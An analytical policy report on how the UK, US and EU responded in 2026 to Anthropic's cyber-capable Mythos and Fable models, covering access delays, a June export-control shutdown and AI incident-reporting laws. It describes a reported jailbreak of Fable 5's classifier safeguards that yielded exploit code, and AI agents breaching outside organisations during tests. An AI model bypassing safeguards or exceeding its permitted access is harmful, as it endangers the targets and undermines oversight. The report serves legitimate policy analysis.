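The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It runs from looking around the network to taking it over, and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged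 16.

These results gave other governments an independent check on the company's claims about its model. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but was cautious, as usual, about whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI had therefore done much of the work of noticing and understanding the new capabilities within a month of the announcement.

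The preparation had begun three years earlier, in April 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. The technology investor Ian Hogarth was appointed to lead it and reported directly to the prime minister. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when the UK hosted a summit where leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their models. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By then it had hired senior researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, helped by a special allowance that could bring total pay to around £145,000, far above normal civil service pay for such jobs.

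AISI is a good example of doing the slow work beforehand, but it can help only with the early stages of a response. It can't order a hospital to repair anything. It advised organisations to install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep logs, which security staff had been hearing for years. It also has no legal power to demand a model. A good relationship with a developer may get a government early access to one model, but it doesn't guarantee access to the next. By September, AISI had not received Anthropic's newer version, Mythos 5.1, according to an insider quoted in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

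### American regulators make room

The United States also had a testing body, CAISI. The Commerce Department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Anthropic was discussing Mythos Preview with both CAISI and CISA when it announced the model.

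CAISI had less stable leadership than its British counterpart. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026, three months after the administration picked him. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report reprinted by ChinaTechNews.com, also reports that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had stepped down in March. Engineers can keep running tests when a director leaves, but it becomes harder for other agencies to know whom to ask.

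The bank regulators acted next in May, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, paused some examinations of the largest banks' cyber defences. Noonan, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report this in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*, citing people familiar with the matter. The pause was meant to give the banks time to repair their systems and the regulators time to understand the new technology. The regulators already controlled the examination schedule, so they needed no money or new law.

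There is a good argument for the pause, because an examination takes up the time of the people who are fixing the flaws. JPMorgan's chief executive said in May that he thought the bank had hundreds of people working on the problem full time. But regulators may learn less about the banks just as the threat grows. The same sources said that examiners were still discussing cyber risks with the banks and that the delay did not mean less oversight. That is plausible, but hard for an outsider to check, because the regulators did not publicly announce the pause.

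Senator Elizabeth Warren thought the response was too weak. In a letter to Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she complained that the Treasury had merely held a meeting and asked for the model, while the administration kept loosening bank supervision. CISA had lost almost a third of its staff in 2025, and the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%. Regulators had also proposed to let examiners act only if a weakness was likely to cause a bank material financial harm, whereas before it was enough that harm was possible. Warren is the committee's senior Democrat and opposed these policies before Mythos existed. Even so, examiners would find it difficult to say that a flaw nobody has exploited yet is "likely" to cause harm, and Mythos Preview had just found thousands of such flaws.

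### The Federal Reserve's wait

Kevin Warsh, President Trump's nominee to succeed Powell as Federal Reserve chairman, discussed Mythos at his confirmation hearing on 21 April. He said the central bank should be forward-looking about such models, according to FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models*. On 15 July, by then chairman, he told senators that he was still asking for access to Mythos and a range of other new models for the Fed and other institutions.

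The Federal Reserve runs some of the systems through which American banks pay each other, so its security matters as much as theirs. Worries about those systems had helped draw Bessent into AI policy, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). Banks feared an outage that would leave them unable to send money.

The wait probably did less damage than it appears. Much of the software a central bank uses comes from companies such as Microsoft, which had access to the model and could send fixes to all their customers. By June, Anthropic was also selling a product that scanned code with its less powerful public models. But suppliers can't check software the Federal Reserve wrote itself, and supervisors who have never used the model can't easily judge what a bank tells them about it.

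In late July, CNBC could not establish whether the Federal Reserve had gained access to the model since Warsh's testimony. The Federal Reserve's vice chair, Michelle Bowman, testified to a House committee later in the year. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* quotes her on working closely with banks and other agencies, but not on whether the Federal Reserve had the model. The gap in access therefore lasted at least 99 days, and nobody has published its end date.

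### What held up access?

Anthropic chose its partners, and the Federal Reserve was not among the organisations it named in April. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, and an industry analyst told CNBC he was surprised that the Federal Reserve was still missing. Anthropic's choice of other partners may account for the absence, but it doesn't explain why a request from such an important institution went unmet. Anthropic did not immediately answer CNBC's questions, and the Federal Reserve declined to comment.

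The administration's quarrel with Anthropic is another candidate. In February the company refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its products, and Trump told federal departments to stop using them. Anthropic sued and won an injunction from a federal judge in San Francisco in March, but on 8 April an appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, according to Fox News' *Bessent, Powell summon Wall Street CEOs for emergency meeting over Anthropic AI*. The rulings left Anthropic barred from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

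The instruction is well documented, but it doesn't explain the wait, because the courts had removed the legal obstacle for civilian agencies before the launch. Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic’s Mythos model* shows the Treasury was asking for the model within about a week. The OCC was testing it by 20 May, eight weeks before Warsh said the Federal Reserve still didn't have it. The quarrel may still have made officials cautious. FedScoop reported that a senior Pentagon official still insisted on the designation after the commerce secretary suggested that Anthropic and Trump were getting on well. No published account connects any of this to the Federal Reserve's request.

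Warsh's explanation suggests that authority within the government was unclear. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he told the Senate, adding that he had put his case to authorities across the government. If Anthropic alone had been deciding, he would have had little reason to lobby other officials. In May, a source told Bloomberg that the European Union would probably need US approval for access, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. *European Commission in talks with Anthropic on Mythos* (Singh, 2026) mentions an earlier report that Washington opposed a wider rollout.

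This seems the most likely of the three explanations, though there is little evidence for it. Warsh didn't say who made the decision, and no source shows that anybody refused him. The restrictions Washington imposed in June applied to later models and lasted 18 days, so they can't explain most of the delay either. Security conditions may have played some part, as they certainly did in Europe.

If Warsh was right, the Federal Reserve needed someone with the power to say yes, and faster procurement wouldn't have helped. A rule written in advance could have named that person and set a deadline for their answer.

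### Brussels

The European Union had a new law, but the European Commission couldn't enforce the relevant part until 2 August, 117 days after the announcement. Until then, it relied on Anthropic to cooperate voluntarily. Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026) reported that Commission officials were talking with the company by mid-April. In May, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it still didn't have access after weeks of trying. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* contrasts this with OpenAI, which was sharing its own cyber model with the Commission.

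Political pressure grew in May. Thirty members of the European Parliament demanded access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined to attend a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Regnier said that once the new powers began, the Commission would make sure it got any access it needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

Anthropic offered ENISA access after a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, but the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains, and the two sides had to agree on terms. A source quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* called these terms the priority. The American restrictions followed, and on 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA still did not have access, according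 to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

ENISA was testing a later version, Mythos 5, on 10 September. The EU had taken 52 days to get an offer and another 104 to use it. The American restrictions covered only 18 of those 104 days, so much of the delay came from working out terms and security arrangements that the EU could have prepared earlier. The Commission now plans to have a secure testing platform by the end of 2026.

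ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. That may be because officials had learned what they needed from months of negotiating over Mythos, or because OpenAI was more willing from the start. The new legal powers might have helped with both models, but the Commission hasn't said whether they did.

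| | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test body | AISI, testing since 2023 | CAISI, with agreements since 2024 | No secure platform of its own until late 2026 |
| How it gets models | Company's consent | Company's consent, with an unclear federal role | Company's consent; legal powers since August |
| First known access to a Mythos model | By April | OCC by 20 May; Federal Reserve not by 15 July | September |

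The British body was first because it already had testers, tests and a working relationship with Anthropic, though three cases don't prove that these were decisive. Anthropic may also have found it easier to share a sensitive model with one small institute in a close American ally than with an agency that serves 27 countries. The American column suggests that having a test body doesn't automatically help the rest of a government, since one bank regulator had the model while another was still asking for it.

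An agency that gets access may also have too few staff to make good use of it. The EU's AI Office began enforcing the new rules with 36 people, and they have many companies to watch besides Anthropic.

### Was the alarm overstated?

Some security professionals were skeptical of the excitement about Mythos Preview. Airbus Protect (2026), which sells security services, argued that earlier excitement about AI in security had usually ended in disappointment. It saw AISI's results as evidence that a familiar arms race was becoming more complex and expensive. The first dramatic claims about Mythos Preview also came from its developer, which benefits when customers think its models are powerful.

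Later evidence partly supports the sceptics. Anthropic itself found that less capable models could discover and exploit flaws in the same way, according to FedScoop's *FBI sees Anthropic’s Mythos as a law enforcement challenge*. An FBI official quoted in that report said in July that the bureau had not yet seen criminals use these abilities at scale, although he expected them to. Noonan and colleagues write that some of the early panic inside the big banks gave way to a long to-do list after several weeks of testing.

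None of this shows that the warning was a mistake. The small number of attacks by July is weak evidence against it, because Anthropic had kept the model away from most attackers and no open-weight model was expected to match it before August. AISI's tests support the claim that the jump was real, although Anthropic wasn't alone for long, because GPT-5.5 was close behind.

The to-do list suggests that the banks found a great deal of work and knew how to do it. An official can accept much of the sceptics' case and still defend the meeting of 7 April. It took up part of a day for five chief executives, so even a small chance that the threat was serious justified it. Pausing examinations needed a stronger reason, because a bank might use the time badly.

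### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By early June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking the flaws, reporting them to the software's maintainers and getting the repairs installed. Many partners were also using the model to write repairs, but a bank, for example, still has to make sure a change to its payment software doesn't stop payments.

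The largest banks started this work well inside the window, but smaller organisations were in a much worse position. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the best available cyber tools, yet only about 200 had Mythos by the summer. On 6 October, 182 days after the announcement, it opened a larger programme in which security professionals could apply for access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. That was too late if open-weight models caught up in four months, and leaves about two months if they take eight.

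A hospital with two computer technicians would struggle even if it got access that day. It may not know which of its systems contain a newly discovered flaw, and it can't take them all offline to find out. It needs people who can install repairs without interrupting care, and none of the government responses in the table supplied them.

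## What happened when Washington restricted two AI models in June 2026?

The Commerce Department cut off everyone's access to two newer Anthropic models while the Federal Reserve was still waiting for access to an older one. The department acted about a day after the White House heard a complaint about the two models' safeguards, and reversed the decision 18 days later.

### Three days from launch to shutdown

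Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations to use in defending software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with what its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as the strongest safeguards the company had applied to any model.

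On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users might be able to get around those safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to Cai and Haslett's (2026) Politico report, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*. By Friday morning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was discussing the model with the White House's chief of staff and its cyber director. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

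The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that evening. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers. Stan (2026) wrote in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

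### A letter that works within hours

An *export control* requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. American law also covers *deemed exports*, in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. For example, showing the technology to a foreign engineer in California can count as an export.

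The Commerce Department usually publishes rules that apply to every exporter, but its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send a single company an *is-informed letter*, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular item. Anthropic's letter took effect immediately, and BIS didn't need a vote in Congress, a budget or a contractor to issue it. The Treasury secretary had joined the calls with Anthropic. But the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and that such letters don't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

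The letter cited two legal powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown considers this use unprecedented in several ways. The department treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas a rule from January 2025 had covered only model weights. It also treated remote use as an export, although BIS had said in three advisory opinions since 2009 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. And it extended a power tied to particular countries to cover every foreign person.

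Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority (The Next Web, 2026). Four House members from both parties had already asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law sets for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler's testimony doesn't settle this, because he compared the department's letter with ordinary licence applications, which go through a different process.

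### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic cut off American users, whom the order didn't restrict, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Asking each user for a passport wouldn't have been enough, since many companies build Claude into their own software. A request may come from a sales tool or an automated agent on behalf of a foreign employee. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such indirect use can also be a deemed export. Mistakes carried civil and criminal penalties, and Anthropic had only 90 minutes to comply, so a complete shutdown was the only safe choice. With a few more days, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving some companies whose staff it could check.

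The order's scope was also a poor match for the danger. Its wording left American criminals free to use Fable 5, but when it was carried out, every American company using the model to repair software lost access.

Including Mythos 5 is even harder to explain. The complaint was that somebody had got around Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, and Anthropic protected it by choosing who could use it. A weakness in Fable 5 was therefore weak evidence of the risk from Mythos 5. The officials may have included Mythos 5 because it was the same model underneath as Fable 5, or because some of its trusted users were foreign. Either way, the organisations defending important software lost their best tool for at least two weeks.

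### How dangerous was the weakness?

Officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past Fable 5's safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic this release would be the first test of the President's new executive order on AI (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Kessler wouldn't confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House, but he denied that a phone call was the basis for the decision and said BIS had relied on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

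Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order, said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

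The argument about narrowness depends on how the safeguards work. Fable 5 relies partly on *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. If a *jailbreak*, or bypass, gets through only this margin, the user gets something the model could safely have provided. The worst kind is a *universal jailbreak*, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours looking for one in Fable 5 without success, but it expected someone to find one eventually.

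Anthropic later gave more detail about the Amazon report. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including one of its smallest and two from OpenAI, and all eight succeeded.

The company has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the research and said it should never have led to an export control. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the department to lift the restrictions. But Moussouris got her copy of the research from Anthropic, and she seems to have been the only outside expert who had read it, so most of the signatories probably relied on second-hand accounts. Fortune (2026)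 quotes a security company's chief executive who had seen the findings and said the research wasn't meant for attacks, but that executive may also be Moussouris.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on whether this particular weakness was dangerous, but it is one-sided because the government hasn't published its own evaluation. Officials also had reason to worry that if Amazon's researchers could find a minor bypass within two days of the launch, other people might find a serious one.

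### Did technical staff check first?

Kessler told the committee that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, was responsible for assessing models, and that the government made "its own independent assessments" of frontier models. That doesn't establish that CAISI tested the reported weakness before BIS sent the letter. NDTV listed cabinet members, Kessler and White House aides among the officials on the calls with Anthropic, but nobody from CAISI.

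Anthropic says it worked with the US government and UK AISI on testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. It also says CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the clearest evidence that technical staff were involved, but it comes from Anthropic, which doesn't say when CAISI tested the original safeguards. If CAISI reached that view before 12 June, the officials who sent the letter either didn't know about it or disagreed with it.

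The House members asked which agencies and outside evaluators had contributed to the decision, and whether the department had tested competing models against the same standard. Such a comparison could have been quick, since Anthropic had already compared Fable 5 with other models by the evening the order arrived. CAISI could have repeated that comparison over the weekend.

### Eighteen days to a way out

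The order had no end date and would remain in force until BIS sent another letter. Nobody had published the conditions for lifting it, so customers did not know how long they would be without the models. In mid-June, prediction markets put the chance of access returning by 1 July at about 55%, according to the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and also let Anthropic's foreign employees use it. According to Anthropic, the partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

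By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless programming work. CAISI had tested the improved safeguards. Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases, according to Lutnick's letter, as quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’: Anthropic says after US lifts curbs*. The company also offered the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power.

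The model's underlying abilities hadn't changed. Lutnick said BIS had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. This wording could mean that the new classifier had made Fable 5 safer, or that officials had realised the original risk was smaller than they thought. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that he also wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

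The writer Anton Leicht describes "agonising rounds of negotiation" in which Anthropic had to explain what classifiers can and can't do. In *Locked Down*, he argues that security officials find a developer's answers unsatisfying because they are about probabilities, such as how unlikely a serious jailbreak is. If he is right, officials spent much of the 18 days learning about the technology, a step that normally comes before the decision.

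### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI ten days before the letter. He had been due to sign a nearly identical one in May but called off the signing at short notice (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives agencies 30 or 60 days for each of its main duties.

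| Duty | Who leads | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Issue directives to protect civilian agencies, and help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools | CISA | 2 July |
| Give priority to defending military and national security systems | Defense Department and an interagency committee | 2 July |
| Form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and repairing software flaws | Treasury | 2 July |
| Check whether existing grants could pay for AI tools that detect flaws | White House budget office | 2 July |
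| Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |
| Create a classified test of models' hacking ability and set a threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |
| Design a voluntary framework for early government access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, moved quickly, issuing a binding directive on 10 June that changed how civilian agencies decide which flaws to repair first. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* calls it the clearest enforceable measure to follow the order, but questions whether small organisations such as rural hospitals have the staff to use the tools the order promises them. On 30 June Anthropic said it would join the clearinghouse, which suggests the Treasury had at least begun to set it up.

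It is harder to establish whether agencies met the other 30-day deadlines, partly because some of the duties are vague. A department can give priority to cyber defence without repairing anything, and the budget office could fulfil its duty by reporting that no grant money was available. The Center for American Progress describes the early-access framework as the final action the order required, which implies that agencies had finished the rest.

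The order says that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing of new models, but the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement ten days later. The two are formally consistent, because the department used export law and the order doesn't change agencies' existing powers. However, the government had also promised in the order to create a test and a threshold for deciding which models needed special treatment. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that these were almost certainly unfinished on 12 June, so the government judged Fable 5 before it had settled its own standard.

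### A framework in private

Under the order, developers can ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is enough time for a technical evaluation, which takes METR a week or two.

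On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework by the deadline, but it wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

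There is a reasonable case for classifying the tests, as the order requires, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. But the order doesn't require secrecy for the rest of the framework, such as how long a review takes or how a company becomes a trusted partner. Smaller AI developers are unhappy about this, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). They can ask whether their model is covered but can't work it out themselves while planning a release.

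The framework is also less voluntary than its name suggests. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's process. OpenAI had already limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

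### Was it right to act first?

Officials sometimes have to act before they know all the facts. If Fable 5's safeguards had really failed, anybody in the world could have used one of the most capable hacking tools ever built, and attackers could have kept using it while officials investigated. Officials can also reverse a shutdown, but not a data theft. Even thezvi, who thinks there was no jailbreak, believes the White House needs the power to take a model offline and deserves some deference in an emergency. He also thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked.

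The strength of this defence depends on how long the investigation takes. Suppose a shutdown costs users $10 million a day, and that attackers would exploit a truly dangerous bypass within two days and do $1 billion of damage (the amounts are invented). If engineers need three days to find out whether the bypass is dangerous, a false alarm costs $30 million, and the shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 3%. If they need 18 days, a false alarm costs $180 million, and the chance has to be above about 15%. A government with good testers can justify a blunt order on weaker evidence because it will learn sooner whether to lift it.

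Anthropic's argument was more about how much damage the bypass could do than about whether it worked. If attackers could get the same help from other models, shutting down Fable 5 would prevent very little harm, even if officials were certain the bypass was real. The government couldn't know whether the order was useful until it checked whether other models gave the same help, which was one of the easier questions to test.

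A short shutdown of Fable 5 therefore seems justified given what officials knew that Friday. Keeping it off for 18 days is much harder to justify, and cutting off the defenders who were using Mythos 5 is harder still. BIS could have exempted those organisations from the start and set the order to lapse after a few days unless CAISI found a serious danger. Neither change would have delayed the shutdown of Fable 5.

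The letter was quick to carry out because one company controlled both models and could switch them off. The same letter would have been useless against an open-weight model.

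## Can reporting duties and legal powers be ready before they are needed?

The White House heard about the suspected weakness in Fable 5 two days after the model's release because officials had asked Amazon for feedback. No law required Amazon to tell them. Governments rely heavily on AI companies to report their own problems, and in other cases in 2026 the news took much longer to arrive.

### How late the news arrived

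An incident involving an AI agent occurred on 18 June 2026 at the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's developer discovered the incident in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it occurred.

In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI says it needed another week to establish that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

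| Incident | Date | Developer found out | Developer told a government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | Unknown |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |

In the Medicare case, at least 44 days passed before the developer knew about the incident, and another 10 to 40 days passed afterwards, depending on when in August it found out. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the second period. If the developer had notified Australia two days after discovery, the government would still have learned of the incident at least 46 days after it happened. Earlier notice therefore depends on how well developers monitor their own agents as much as on how quickly they report.

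In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the incident publicly four days before the developer worked out whose agents were involved. A government that relied only on developers' reports would have learned of it after the public did. It makes sense to let victims report too, as California already does.

Outsiders can't tell whether companies are notifying officials faster unless the companies publish when they discovered each incident and when they reported it. At a panel on these incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that voluntary reports had proven insufficient. He wants mandatory reporting, the power to investigate serious incidents, and a better view of how companies use models internally.

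### What developers have to report

Three laws on AI incidents are developed enough to compare. California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |
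| RAISE Act | Broadly similar incidents | 72 hours | New York State, through a new office in its financial regulator |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days, or less for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities |

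The weakest part of California's law is its rule for when companies must report incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that companies must report incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even if nobody is hurt, companies must also report a model that deceives its developer in order to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Companies would probably not have had to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody and began inside a test.

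Even the starting point of the deadline has caused confusion. The California Legislature gave developers 15 days from *discovering* an incident, but an analysis prepared for the California State Assembly describes the limit as 15 days from the incident itself. In a case like Medicare, the second reading would have made the report due on 3 July, weeks before the developer knew about the incident.

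SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is useful because a company may have a dangerous model for months before anyone else can use it. The default interval is three months, according to the California Office of Emergency Services web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. Three months is most of a four-month response window. The California Legislature also exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. Companies may be franker in confidential reports, but researchers won't be able to fill in the missing dates in the table of incidents.

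Of the two European reporting duties, the one in Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful ones. Developers have had to comply since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026. The duty requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadline for an initial report at 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

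Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and sources disagree about whether it applies yet. In 2026 the EU postponed its main duties for high-risk systems in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those duties, which suggests that it took effect in August 2026 as planned. But it binds only the providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. So the article may be formally in force but have little effect before December 2027. This matters to a company selling recruitment software, but the relevant duty for a sudden jump in a frontier model's abilities is Article 55, which the delays don't affect.

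### Laws in years, promises in weeks

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. The Commission could begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Duties for most high-risk systems had been due to start the same month, but standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply. The EU therefore delayed those duties to December 2027, and delayed the duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028.

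Some of that time was useful. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, but legislators added them during negotiations after ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. If the EU had finished its law in a year, it would have had to start again in 2023. A slow legislature can respond to new developments while it is still working on a bill, but those that come just after the final vote have to wait for an amendment.

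The Commission can now demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, all without new legislation. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A request for information is the obvious first step because it needs much less evidence than a withdrawal. But the AI Office has a small staff, so studying the answers would be harder than requesting them.

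American states have moved faster. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws, lists the bill as proposed on 7 January 2025 and enacted on 29 September, 265 days later. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had a head start because he had already written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down, and Newsom is now asking for both.

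The quickest alternative to legal duties is a voluntary promise from companies. On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits, though the accord left room for later regulation. Trump called it a way for the companies to "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

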